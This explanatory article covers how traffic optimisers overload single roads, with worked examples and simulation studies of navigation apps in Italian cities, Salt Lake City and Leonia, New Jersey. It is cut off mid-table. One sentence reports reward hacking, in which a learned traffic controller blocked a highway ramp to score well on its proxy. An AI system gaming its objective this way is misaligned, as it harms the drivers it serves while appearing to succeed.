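# How traffic optimisation overloads one road, and the costs its objective leaves out

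## Why an optimiser can send every vehicle down one road

Traffic optimisation means choosing routes, signal timings, speeds or tolls so that a transport network performs as well as possible by some measure. Planners once did this mainly with equations and counts of passing cars. Software now does much of it minute by minute. Navigation apps pick a route for each driver, and controllers divide the green time at junctions. Related methods guide aircraft and move data between computers. Each of these systems has an objective function, a number it is designed to minimise or maximise. For roads, this is usually total travel time or average speed.

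Both are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. A city that wants good traffic also wants quiet streets, few crashes, clean air and road surfaces that last. Travel time simplifies even what a single driver wants. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan's textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (2025) lists reliability, tolls, distance, accident risk, potholes and scenery among the things people may consider when choosing a route. It then starts from travel time alone because it is modelling commuters at peak hours.

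A system that scores well on such a number can still send far too many vehicles down one road. A road's capacity is the largest flow of traffic it can sustain. Its load is the traffic that tries to use it, and any load above capacity waits in a queue. Boyles and colleagues give an example with 7,000 drivers an hour and two routes. One route takes 20 minutes when empty and can carry 4,400 vehicles an hour; the other takes 10 minutes and can carry 2,200. When all the drivers look for the quickest route, 3,624 of them end up on the smaller road, 65 per cent above its capacity, while the larger one has room for another 1,000. The two roads together can carry only 6,600 vehicles an hour, so an excess of 400 was unavoidable, but the drivers' choices put 1,424 more on the smaller road than it can carry.

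### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

Most of what goes wrong in large networks already happens with two roads. The economist Arthur Pigou described the original example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers want to go from one place to another. A wide road always takes 1 minute, however many drivers use it. A narrow road is more direct but gets congested, so the trip takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it.

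Each driver compares the two roads. The trip on the narrow road takes 0.6 minutes with 600 cars and 0.999 minutes with 999 cars, which is still less than the 1 minute the wide road takes. The narrow road is never slower, so all 1,000 drivers take it. Each trip then takes 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes, and the wide road is empty. Transport researchers call this a user equilibrium, a pattern of routes in which no driver can save time by switching alone.

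A planner who could assign the routes would do better. With x drivers on the narrow road, the total time is

x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1

and this is smallest at x = 500. The drivers on the narrow road then spend half a minute each, those on the wide road spend a minute each, and the total comes to 250 + 500 = 750 driver-minutes. A quarter of the travel time disappears and nobody's trip gets longer. This is the system optimum, the pattern of routes with the lowest total cost over all drivers. Boyles and colleagues picture a benevolent dictator who assigns every route so as to minimise average delay.

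When drivers choose for themselves, more than 500 take the narrow road because part of the delay they cause falls on other people. With 500 cars already there, one more driver who switches from the wide road saves half a minute but adds a thousandth of a minute to each of the 500 other trips, which also totals half a minute. That switch leaves total travel time unchanged and the next one increases it, but each driver who switches feels only their own saving. The delay to the others is an externality, a cost or benefit that a decision places on people who had no say in it.

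The general rule is short. If a road takes t(x) minutes with x cars on it, the full cost of one more car, its marginal cost, is

t(x) + x · t′(x)

where t′(x) is the extra time that one more car adds to each trip. The first term is the newcomer's own trip and the second is the delay to everyone else. At user equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places have equal travel times. At the system optimum they have equal marginal costs. On the narrow road the marginal cost is 2x/1000, and it reaches the wide road's 1 minute at exactly 500 cars. A toll worth half a minute would lead self-interested drivers to the same split, which is the reasoning behind New York's congestion charge.

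Improving the crowded road does not help much either. Boyles and colleagues give a version with 30 vehicles, where one road always takes 50 minutes and the other takes 45 minutes plus one for every car on it. Five cars use the second road, and every trip takes 50 minutes. Engineers then upgrade that road to take 40 minutes plus half a minute per car. Drivers move across until it carries 20 cars, four times as many as before, and every trip takes 50 minutes again.

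### Harm to people who are not driving

So far only drivers have counted. Suppose the narrow road runs past houses, and every car on it does harm to the residents, through noise, fumes and danger, that they would value at 0.4 minutes. (Expressing harm in minutes is crude, but it allows one sum.) The total becomes

x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) + 0.4x

and the best number of cars on the narrow road falls to 500(1 − 0.4) = 300.

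| Cars on the narrow road | Drivers' time | Harm to residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (user equilibrium) | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 500 (least travel time) | 750 | 200 | 950 |
| 300 (least total cost) | 790 | 120 | 910 |

A planner who counts only drivers' time will reject the 300-car plan, since it takes 40 more driver-minutes than the 500-car plan. Faster computers and better traffic data will not change that decision, because the sum leaves out the harm to residents, 0.4 minutes per car. Somebody has to include that harm and choose its value. If it were set at a full minute per car, the right number of cars would be zero.

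In this example, relieving congestion also halves the harm, but that is partly luck. If the narrow road never clogged and always took 0.9 minutes, the plan with the least travel time would send all 1,000 cars past the houses. This would save 100 driver-minutes but cause the residents harm equivalent to 400. If the harm were counted, the best plan would send no cars past the houses.

### Travel times treated as fixed

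A plain shortest-path program takes one travel time for each road, adds up the times along each route and returns the route with the smallest total. It does not account for how the narrow road slows down as it fills, which the planner uses to find the 500/500 split.

This is sensible for a single car, which hardly changes the travel times, but it causes trouble when the same program routes a thousand. If the narrow road takes a fixed c minutes and the wide road a fixed d minutes, the predicted total is c·x + d·(1000 − x), a straight line in x whose lowest point is at one end. Unless c and d are equal, the plan with the lowest predicted total puts every car on the quicker road, however small the difference. Transport modellers call this an all-or-nothing assignment. On Pigou's roads, the program would start with an empty narrow road that takes no time and predict a total of zero, but the actual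 total would be 1,000.

Boyles and colleagues give an example of a program that keeps correcting itself this way. Fifty travellers choose between a top road that takes 10 minutes plus one per car and a bottom road that takes 20 minutes plus one per car. The top road is quicker when both are empty, so the program sends all 50 there, and it slows to 60 minutes. The bottom road still takes 20 minutes, so the program moves everybody to it, and it slows to 70 minutes while the top road drops back to 10. The program can keep switching them back and forth forever. At user equilibrium, 30 travellers would take the top road and 20 the bottom, at 40 minutes each.

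Total travel time on this network is about 1,988 traveller-minutes at the system optimum and 2,000 at the user equilibrium, so well-informed travellers who each choose their own fastest route add less than 1 per cent. The all-or-nothing plans take 3,000 and 3,500. A common fix is to move only a fraction of the travellers at each step, starting with half, then a third, then a quarter, until the swings die out.

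A planner can also wrongly treat traffic flows as fixed. In an example that the textbook adapts from M. J. Smith, two roads meet at a traffic signal, and one can discharge twice as many cars per minute of green as the other. An engineer retimes the signal to suit the present flows, drivers respond by changing roads, and the engineer retimes it again. Each retiming looks like an improvement for the flows just measured, but traffic drifts towards the road with the smaller discharge rate. The trip takes 2.11 minutes before the first adjustment, 2.26 after it, 5.11 after ten and 16.58 after twenty, and it keeps growing without limit.

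### Braess's paradox

Adding a road can cause the same crowding in a network that previously worked reasonably well. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the standard example in German in 1968, and Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) published it in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*.

In the usual version, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end through either A or B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the end each take T/100 minutes with T cars on them. The other two roads, from the start to B and from A to the end, always take 45 minutes. The two routes are equivalent, so 2,000 drivers take each one, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

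Now a link opens between A and B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it reaches A in 20 minutes, crosses to B and needs about 20 more to reach the end, so the trip takes about 40 minutes instead of the usual 65. As more drivers switch, both clogging roads slow down, but switching still saves time because a clogging road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, while the alternative takes 45. The switching stops only when every car uses the link. Each trip then takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need 85. All 4,000 drivers would be better off if the link closed.

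The link can still shorten the average journey slightly. Total travel time is lowest when 500 cars use the link and 1,750 take each of the old routes. Those 500 drivers take 45 minutes and the others take 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. That average is about 19 seconds shorter than without the link, but achieving it requires most drivers to travel 22.5 minutes longer than the 500 who use the link.

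In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) use a four-car version of Braess's network with the same trip times of 65 and 80 minutes, and they stress that nothing in it has malfunctioned. Each car gives its occupant the shortest trip available, given what the other cars are doing. This is therefore not reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse at the goal it stood for, as a learned traffic controller did when it blocked a highway ramp.

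### How large the loss can be

Computer scientists measure this kind of loss with the price of anarchy, which is total travel time at user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. For Pigou's two roads it is 1,000/750, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that the ratio never exceeds 4/3, whatever the network's size or layout, when delays are linear, meaning that each road takes a constant time plus a constant amount per car. For Braess's network with the link open, the ratio is about 1.24.

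The potential loss is larger when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. Formulas in Boyles and colleagues give a maximum ratio of about 1.63 when travel times are quadratic in traffic and 1.90 when they are cubic. If a road's travel time approaches infinity as it nears capacity, the ratio has no upper limit.

Real cities seem to fall well below these extremes. Boyles and colleagues put the typical gap at a few per cent, citing work on Istanbul and Chicago. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22, which is an upper bound on the true figure. So selfish driving seems to add fairly little to total travel time. But Boyles and colleagues add that flows on particular roads can differ by much more than the totals do, and a good citywide average does little for a resident of one badly overloaded street.

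The 4/3 bound also covers only drivers' time. When harm to residents beside the narrow road is included, the selfish pattern gives a total of 1,400, when 910 was possible. The ratio of 1.54 exceeds the bound even though all the network's delays are linear, and it grows without limit as the harm per car grows.

A navigation app could recover some of the time drivers lose by each choosing the fastest route, without tolls or orders, if they accepted slightly slower routes. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study drivers who will accept any route within a small percentage of the fastest. On a single pair of Pigou's roads, a tolerance of 1 per cent cuts total travel time by only about 1 per cent. The saving is much larger with ten such pairs in a row. Left alone, everyone takes the narrow road all ten times and needs 10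 minutes. Suppose instead that each tenth of the drivers takes the wide road on one stretch, a different stretch for each group. Every narrow road then carries nine-tenths of the traffic, and every trip takes 9.1 minutes, 9 per cent less than before. A driver who stayed on narrow roads throughout would need 9.0 minutes, so each driver accepts a route about 1 per cent slower than the best available.

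The same tolerance can also make total travel time worse. Cheng and Jiang show that, on general networks with linear delays, a 1 per cent tolerance can raise or lower the total by up to roughly 10 per cent. The benefit depends on the app steering traffic towards a lower total, and drivers who simply ignore small differences in travel time may raise it instead.

### Five causes of concentration

These examples contain several separate mistakes that are easy to run together, since all of them end with too many cars on one road. Five causes are worth keeping apart:

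1. The system treats costs as fixed when they rise with load.
2. Each driver's own time counts, and the delay to other drivers does not.
3. Harm to people who are not driving is missing from the objective.
4. The objective is a total, which ignores who bears the cost.
5. Many decisions rest on the same late information.

They matter separately because a guard against one may do nothing about another. A guard here is any limit, price, added cost term or monitor meant to stop load or harm from building up on one component. For example, a perfect delay model would stop the fifty travellers from flipping between roads but would not change the harm to residents.

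A total doesn't show how travel time or harm is distributed. At the 500/500 split, half the drivers spend twice as long on the road as the other half, but the total is 750 regardless of which drivers take the slow road or how many days in a row they take it. Similarly, if each passing car counts as 0.4 minutes of harm to residents, the total is 120 minutes whether 300 cars pass one row of houses or 150 pass each of two rows. The same problem arises where flight paths run over the same homes.

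In *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021) model how late information affects traffic over time. Drivers choose between two identical roads and are more likely to take the one that an app reports as quicker, but the report is always out of date by a fixed amount. When the delay is short, traffic swings from one road to the other and the swings fade. Past a critical delay, the swings grow because drivers keep joining the road that was quicker when the sensors measured it. By the time the queue shows up in the app, that road is overfull, and the next wave of drivers goes to the other one. Eventually more cars enter one road than can leave it. Almost every new driver then picks the other road, which jams as well. In the run that Krall and colleagues plot, this happens with an inflow of only about 85 per cent of the two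 roads' combined capacity.

Designers of cooperative learning systems commonly use one shared objective. If every vehicle's objective is total travel time, each car takes into account the delay it causes other drivers. Once 500 others are on the narrow road, a car counts half a minute for its own trip there and half a minute of added delay across the other drivers, so it has no reason to prefer that road to the wide one. The traffic splits 500/500. Even this result depends on people going along with the shared objective. Kwon and colleagues say that such an objective is "not a balm", because commuters want to shorten their own trip, not the average trip of a city.

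Giving every car the same goal does not remove the other causes of overloading. If the cars treat travel times as fixed, they will all compute the same straight-line objective and choose the same end of it, which puts them all on one road. If their shared goal is the least travel time, they will send 500 vehicles past the houses when 300 would be best, because that goal leaves out the harm to residents. A designer can add that harm to the goal, but the improvement then comes from the added term, and sharing the goal only makes the cars agree on it. Kwon and colleagues tried several such shared measures on the four-car network. One was an invented emissions score that credited each route with the trees planted along it. The shortcut had the most trees, so lowering emissions by that score meant sending more cars over it, even where this lengthened people's commutes.

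An objective that measures only a group's total reward also ignores how the work and rewards are divided. Kwon and colleagues ran a game in which seven learning agents earned reward by eating apples, which stopped growing if a nearby river got too dirty. Agents that all pursued the group's total reward did well as a group, but two or three of them cleaned the river constantly while the rest ate. When the objective included a penalty for unequal rewards, the group earned about as much and shared it far more evenly. On the four-car network, a similar penalty led to a shorter average commute than optimising for commute time alone, apparently because it helped the learning process settle on a good solution.

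Agents with the right goal and the right delay model can still overload a road if their information is late. Suppose the last report showed 300 cars on the narrow road. At that load, one more car there adds 0.6 minutes to the total travel time, against 1 minute on the wide road, so an agent minimising the total should choose the narrow road. If 1,000 cars receive the report together and all reason this way, all 1,000 go there. In the model of Krall and colleagues, reporting an average over past traffic instead of the latest reading kept the roads flowing when reports were well out of date, but made matters worse when they were nearly current. Giving the information to fewer drivers also helped, because those without it did not switch roads with the rest.

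## A simulation of navigation services in Florence, Milan and Rome

A navigation app chooses each driver's route separately, without accounting for the delay or fumes that the driver's car will cause for other people. Nobody can run the same rush hour in a real city both with and without apps to measure their combined effect, so *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) simulates it for Florence, Milan and Rome. As more simulated drivers followed an app, the traffic used fewer roads. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at first. In heavy traffic, though, the savings often stopped growing or shrank once most drivers followed an app, and in Rome several services ended up raising emissions.

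### How the simulation works

The simulated trips are based on GPS traces of private cars. The researchers divided each city into squares one kilometre wide, counted the morning trips between each pair of squares, and drew simulated trips in the same proportions. *Navigation Services Amplify Concentration of Traffic and Emissions in Our Cities* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports 113,323 GPS trips for Milan but only 5,477, by 1,184 vehicles, for Florence. That small Florence sample set the pattern for up to 30,000 simulated cars.

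For every simulated trip, the team requested a route from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They used three TomTom settings: one for the fastest route, one that balances time against distance, and an eco-routing setting that balances time against fuel. They then simulated the routes in SUMO, an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center that moves each car individually and reproduces queues, traffic lights and slowdowns.

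The team raised the share of drivers who followed a service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points. At each step they ran the simulation ten times, each time with a different random selection of followers. The other drivers chose their own routes, under a rule meant to imitate human error. The team simulated each city in light traffic and in traffic close to jamming, with 10,000 and 30,000 cars in Florence, 30,000 and 65,000 in Milan, and 25,000 and 75,000 in Rome.

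In the main results, all the followers use the same service. When the team split them equally among four services, traffic used more roads if every vehicle followed a service, because the services often recommend different routes. Emissions were close to the average of the results for the four services used separately.

### Fewer roads in use

In this study, route diversity is the number of road segments used by at least one car. It rose very slightly as the first few drivers followed an app, presumably because a mix of guided and unguided drivers covers more streets than either group alone. It began to fall when somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent of drivers followed one, depending on the city and the service. The ranges below cover the different services in heavy traffic.

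| City | Largest rise in route diversity at low use | Fall at full use | Major roads' share of CO2 at no use | Major roads' share at full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 0.15–1.05% | 11.80–14.34% | 17.61% | 36.25% |
| Milan | 0.08–0.34% | 3.79–6.87% | 9.94% | 26.42% |
| Rome | 0.01–0.41% | 9.73–14.26% | 26.02% | 33.66% |

The fall happens because a service tends to give everyone making the same trip the same route, and a few busy connections account for a large part of a city's trips.

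The number of road segments used is a crude measure of concentration because it counts a street with one car all morning the same as a street with a thousand. A fall of 14 per cent might mean only that some back streets lost their last few cars. The emissions on each road show a larger change. Motorways and main arteries make up about 6 per cent of the network, yet their share of CO2 doubled in Florence and rose more than two and a half times in Milan. Increasing the share of drivers using navigation services from half to all also moved a further 2.0 per cent of total emissions in Florence, 2.3 per cent in Milan and 3.9 per cent in Rome onto the most polluted fifth of road segments.

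### Emissions in light and heavy traffic

In light traffic, the apps mostly reduced CO2 emissions, and the reductions grew as more drivers used them. When all drivers used them, emissions fell by 2 to 5 per cent in Florence and 7 to 11 per cent in Milan. In Rome, three services cut emissions by up to 3.7 per cent, but Bing Maps, Google Maps and TomTom's fastest setting raised them by 1 to 2.4 per cent.

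In heavy traffic, navigation apps saved more CO2 in Florence and Milan but increased emissions more in Rome. The table gives the percentage of CO2 saved compared with a city where nobody follows an app. The level of use that saved the most is in brackets, and a minus sign means that emissions rose.

| Service | Florence, best | Florence, full use | Milan, best | Milan, full use | Rome, best | Rome, full use |
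|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 26.8 (80%) | 26.4 | 12.0 (70%) | 9.1 | 1.6 (20%) | −9.1 |
| Mapbox | 27.9 (80%) | 26.6 | 12.8 (60%) | 11.5 | 2.1 (40%) | −4.6 |
| Google Maps | 27.3 (70%) | 26.0 | 19.9 (100%) | 19.9 | 2.2 (40%) | −2.2 |
| TomTom, fastest | 26.5 (70%) | 24.1 | 21.1 (100%) | 21.1 | 3.7 (40%) | −0.5 |
| TomTom, shortest | 27.6 (80%) | 26.8 | 22.0 (100%) | 22.0 | 4.9 (60%) | 2.9 |
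| TomTom, eco | 27.4 (80%) | 26.8 | 22.1 (100%) | 22.1 | 5.2 (70%) | 3.7 |

Cornacchia and colleagues write that for most services the environmental benefits vanish beyond 60 to 80 per cent use. That is too strong for two of the three cities. In Florence the savings fall by one or two percentage points but stay above 24 per cent, and in Milan four of the six services do best when everybody uses them. The press coverage went further. Sky TG24 titled its article *Navigatori satellitari fanno male all'ambiente* ("Satnavs are bad for the environment", 2026), although Cornacchia says more mildly in it that the apps can help an individual driver, but that giving many drivers similar directions can have unwanted effects on the city.

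### Why Rome does worse than Florence

Both patterns can occur with only two roads. Suppose 1,000 cars choose between a long road, where each car emits 600 grams of CO2 whatever the traffic, and a direct road, where each emits 400 grams plus 0.4 grams for every car on it. Without an app, 100 drivers take the direct road and 900 take the long one. An app using records of this typical traffic calculates that a car on the direct road emits 440 grams, so it sends everyone who requests a route down the direct road.

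| Drivers who follow the app | Cars on the direct road | Total CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 584 kg |
| One in six | 250 | 575 kg |
| One in three | 400 | 584 kg |
| All | 1,000 | 800 kg |

The app reduces total CO2 while the direct road has spare capacity. After that, each new follower adds more CO2 than they save. How soon this happens depends on the road. If each car on the direct road added only 0.1 grams to the others' emissions, the total would keep falling as more drivers followed the app, reaching 500 kilograms when everybody did.

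Florence and Milan seem to have more spare capacity on their main roads than Rome. In Florence, the services moved traffic towards an arterial road that unguided drivers used only moderately, so it had room for more cars. Before any drivers followed an app, Rome's major roads produced 26 per cent of the city's CO2, compared with 18 per cent in Florence and 10 per cent in Milan. Rome also has a sparse network with long road segments, which probably gives drivers fewer ways round a jam.

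### Eco-routing for one driver and for a whole network

The app in the two-road example already picks the route with the lowest emissions for each driver, and total emissions still rise. TomTom's eco-routing has the same problem, because its objective includes the fuel the driver's own car will burn but not the extra fuel other cars will burn when that car slows them down. In Rome it did better than every other service at full use, but its savings peaked at 70 per cent use and then declined. Its routes also overlap heavily with TomTom's shortest routes, so in practice the fuel term changes little.

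Better traffic data would remove only part of the loss. If the app always knew the current emissions on both roads, it would keep sending drivers to the direct road until it carried 500 cars, when each car there would also emit 600 grams. No driver could then emit less by switching roads, but the total would be 600 kilograms, which is more than with no app. The lowest total, 575 kilograms, needs only 250 cars on the direct road. As with travel time, the total is lowest when an extra car would add the same amount on either road, not when each car emits the same amount on both.

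Outcomes on real networks are usually better than in this example. In *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) modelled commuting in six US cities and compared drivers who minimise only time with drivers who weigh time and carbon together. Eco-routing lowered total emissions even though each driver still considered only their own trip. But as the population grew, eco-routing drivers crowded onto shorter routes and created what Shi and colleagues call carbon bottlenecks on 0.46 per cent of road links. In the model, widening those links cut emissions by 3 per cent and travel time by 28 per cent. The model ties the number of trips to population, so it leaves out any extra driving that the wider roads might attract. Shi and colleagues also cite Antúnez and Levin (2023), who found that greater use of eco-routing raised emissions in some cities and lowered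 them in others.

A smaller simulation shows that a fleet's total CO2 can fall while some of its drivers emit more. In *Routing Around the Queue*, Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which passing cars report their travel time and CO2 to a roadside unit, which then advises the cars behind them. Drivers could take a direct road with two traffic lights or a bypass 6 per cent longer with none. In light traffic the advice made no clear difference. In heavy traffic it cut total CO2 by 3.28 per cent, because the system could detect the long queue that had formed on the direct road. Drivers who had started out on the direct road emitted 7.7 per cent less on average, but those who had started out on the bypass emitted 10.4 per cent more, because the system moved nearly half of them off it.

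Their first measure of emissions, CO2 per second, was also a bad proxy. A car waiting at a red light emits very little per second, so a jammed road looked clean. The team replaced this measure with CO2 per metre driven.

### How far to trust the three-city result

The services in the Italian simulation had no data on the traffic that their own advice created. Cornacchia and colleagues asked for routes on future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic. This kept out real accidents on the day of the request, which would have had no counterpart in the simulated city. But it also meant that the services treated travel times as fixed, which is the first of the five causes of concentration. A live app would detect a growing queue and send later drivers elsewhere. This would probably spread the traffic out and recover some of Rome's losses, unless the information arrived so late that drivers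 swung from one road to another, as in the model of Krall and colleagues. The figures for full use are best read as the effect of good maps and typical speeds without feedback.

The comparison also depends on how the simulated drivers behave without an app. The GPS traces recorded real drivers' routes, but the team used only the start and end points. The program multiplies the expected time on each road segment by a random number, and an unguided driver takes the route that is then fastest. In the 2024 version, Cornacchia and colleagues drew that number from between 1 and 5. The errors partly cancel over a long trip, but where two similar streets run side by side, the random numbers will send some cars down each. The rule therefore spreads out unguided traffic by design, so some of the measured fall in route diversity must be due to that artificial starting point. The rule may also make unguided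 drivers worse at finding good routes than real commuters are, which would exaggerate the apps' benefits. A saving of 27 per cent in Florence seems very high for route advice alone.

The researchers call their estimates conservative because guided and unguided cars share the same roads and affect each other. This reasoning holds for comparisons between the two groups within one simulation run, but not for the main results, which compare a city where nobody uses an app with one where everybody does.

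Concentrating traffic may not be bad. Most of the concentration took place on motorways and arteries, which planners built to carry heavy traffic, and every car that moves there leaves some smaller street quieter. Residents who complain about apps usually have the opposite grievance, that motorway traffic now comes past their homes. CO2 warms the climate equally wherever cars emit it, so concentrating the same emissions on fewer roads does no extra climate damage. The harm from noise and exhaust fumes, however, depends on how many people live nearby. The study finds that noise and fumes rise and fall almost exactly with CO2 on each road, but it does not count the people living along those roads, so it gives a motorway through fields the same weight as an artery lined with flats.

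### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

Google researchers had earlier reached a more favourable result with the same simulator. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) modelled a day in December 2020 in Salt Lake City, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. The researchers started from the routes that drivers had taken, according to phone location records, then gave randomly chosen cars the fastest route that Google Maps could offer. On average, the guided drivers saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their CO2, and those whose route changed saved 12.5 and 3.4 per cent.

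The Salt Lake City results are consistent with the Italian ones. The number of guided cars matched the number of requests that Google Maps received at that hour, so the study describes actual use of one app rather than a city where everyone follows it. The Italian simulation also shows savings at low use. The Salt Lake City simulation updated travel times every ten minutes, so the apps had more current information and their advice accounted for queues as they formed. Traffic was also lighter than usual because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

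Another difference is that Arora and colleagues report savings for the guided drivers only, while the Italian figures cover every car. Suppose the direct road in the example above has 250 cars on it and an app moves 150 more there from the long road. Each newcomer's emissions drop from 600 to 560 grams, nearly 7 per cent, which saves 6 kilograms in total. The 250 original drivers go from 500 to 560 grams each, which adds 15 kilograms. A study of only the newcomers would show a clear benefit, even though total emissions rose by 9 kilograms. Nothing published shows that this happened in Salt Lake City, but savings for guided drivers alone are not enough to rule it out.

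Arora and colleagues expected the savings to grow as congestion returned after the pandemic. The simulation results for Florence and Milan support this expectation, since the apps saved far more CO2 there in heavy traffic than in light traffic. The results for Rome don't support it, at least once most drivers use an app.

### Measuring and raising route diversity

A city can only spread its traffic if its roads offer reasonable alternatives. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, propose a score for this, called DiverCity. For a given trip, a program looks for up to ten routes and keeps those that cost at most 30 per cent more than the fastest. The score is

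number of routes kept × (1 − their average overlap)

so it runs from 0, when there is only one route, to 10, when there are ten that share no roads. On one trip of about 24 kilometres in Mumbai, the program kept six routes, but the score was only 2.18. That implies an average overlap of about 64 per cent. A trip of the same length in Tokyo scored 9.

Across 56 cities, Tokyo had the highest typical score at 8.7 and Mumbai the lowest at 5.3. Rome's was 6.4, the third lowest of those the researchers single out. Its score also dips unusually 10 to 12 kilometres from the centre, where the ring road runs, because the ring road is so much faster than the surrounding streets that most good routes nearby use it. This is consistent with Rome's poor results in the simulation, although the score is based on the road map and doesn't account for traffic.

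The link between scores and congestion is modest. The researchers found no link under normal conditions, but the 5 per cent of trips with the worst peak-hour delays made up 12.5 per cent of trips with scores near 0 and 2.2 per cent of those with scores near 10.

They suggest lowering speed limits on ring roads, motorways and other major roads so that other routes become competitive. In most cities the score rose most when they halved the limits, and they report that moderate cuts added little travel time. In Mumbai lower limits had no effect. A slower motorway could push traffic into streets with homes and schools, which would raise the score but make life worse for the people there.

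Changing the advice that navigation apps give does not require rebuilding or slowing any roads. In simulations, Nanni and Pappalardo (*Navigation services and urban sustainability*, 2023) found that adding some randomness to suggested routes may reduce the harm from everyone following their own best route. In another simulation, by Pedreschi, Cornacchia and colleagues, total CO2 fell when about half of the cars followed the suggestions and the rest took partly random routes. On the two roads above, an app that everybody used could reach the 575-kilogram minimum by sending a random quarter of drivers down the direct road. The other three-quarters would have to accept a route that is worse for them than the direct road. Whether they would accept it cannot be tested in a simulation, which is one reason Google's later trial of rerouting drivers in ten US cities matters.

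## Highway traffic sent through residential streets

The services in the Italian simulation relied on typical traffic and gathered cars onto major roads. When a highway jams, a live app can instead send drivers through residential streets if that is the quickest way round. Complaints about this go back to about 2015 and have come from places including Los Angeles and Fremont, California. Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, went further than most by closing its streets to outsiders, and then spent four years defending the closures.

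### Leonia's closed streets

Leonia had 9,304 residents in 2020, according to the Borough of Leonia's master plan (2022). It lies about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York City, and Interstates 80 and 95 bring commuters to the bridge through the same area. When Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, detects a jam on one of these highways, it suggests a local road that avoids it, according to SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018). Some residents said their streets were so full in the morning that they could not leave their driveways. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief, who had 18 officers, blamed the apps, which the station said were steering thousands of cars a day into the town.

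In January 2018 Leonia banned through traffic from 60 side streets for nine hours a day, seven days a week, as The Press Group's *Englewood 'In Limbo' as Leonia Street Fight Continues* reports. Residents and anyone travelling to or from a place in the town could still use the streets. Other drivers risked a $200 fine, up to 15 days in jail, or both.

The closures calmed the streets, according to a CityLab report summarised in *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018). But in News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*, the town's attorney says that Leonia never enforced the ban. Some parents complained that they were getting stopped on the school run, so the attorney may have meant only that nobody was fined. If the CityLab report and the attorney are both right, navigation apps probably kept much of the traffic away. CBS News reported that Waze and other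 apps showed the streets as off-limits to non-locals, and an app that marks a street this way is unlikely to route commuters down it.

Shops in Leonia said they were losing customers, and within a month the town promised friendlier signs, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018). Jacqueline Rosa, who drove through Leonia every day on her way home to Edgewater, sued the town. The state's Department of Transportation joined her case after the attorney general said the closures "weren't legally valid", according to Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*.

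In *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, the trial judge, Bariso (2018), ruled against the town that August because it had closed streets without the required state approval. Many of the closed streets met Grand Avenue, a state road, and under New Jersey law a local traffic rule that affects a state road has no force unless the state transportation department approves it. The town also had to tell the navigation apps that its streets were open again.

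Leonia passed revised closures in September and asked the judge to reconsider. He refused in October, partly on the grounds that residents faced "no tangible harm" apart from extra traffic and could leave for work or school a few minutes earlier. He was applying a legal test for urgent relief, and Leonia's lawyers had not claimed any specific harm. Still, he measured the burden on residents in minutes on the road, as an app would, and left out noise, fumes and danger.

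The revised closures covered about 55 streets. The state's transport commissioner rejected them based on a 1955 legal opinion, without examining the town's evidence. Appeal judges in the Superior Court of New Jersey told her to review the closures properly (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*, 2020). She did so and rejected them again, and the court upheld that decision (*In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*, 2022).

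By then the two sides disagreed about the basic facts. The commissioner said the state's traffic counts did not show that drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge caused Leonia's rush-hour problems. The town relied heavily on a study from 1998, which is too old to show anything about navigation apps. Drivers had used Leonia as a shortcut for decades, and nothing in the court record shows how much traffic the apps added.

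The ban has no legal force today because the 2022 ruling left the state's refusal in place. Leonia's online borough code still includes the ban and its $200 penalty. The town's master plan, adopted a month before the ruling, aims instead for traffic calming, which means changing streets to slow cars down.

### How a one-minute saving fills a street

A navigation program uses a map that records the length, speed and class of each stretch of road, such as motorway or residential street. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the route search for computer science students in which the time to cross each stretch depends on when the car gets there. The road's class can help estimate the speed, but unless a designer adds a penalty for residential streets, the search counts a minute there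 the same as a minute on a motorway.

Cars on a quiet street move at their free-flow speed, the speed they reach with no traffic in the way. At 25 miles an hour, two miles of residential street take about 5 minutes. Two miles of highway take 2 minutes at 60 miles an hour but 12 minutes in a queue moving at 10, so the street is faster only when the highway is jammed.

Suppose a jammed highway takes 20 minutes and a route through a neighbourhood takes 19. Fifty local drivers an hour already use the neighbourhood street, and every 300 extra cars add a minute to the trip.

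| Cars an hour on the street | Trip by the street | Saving over the highway | A car passes the houses every |
|---|---|---|---|
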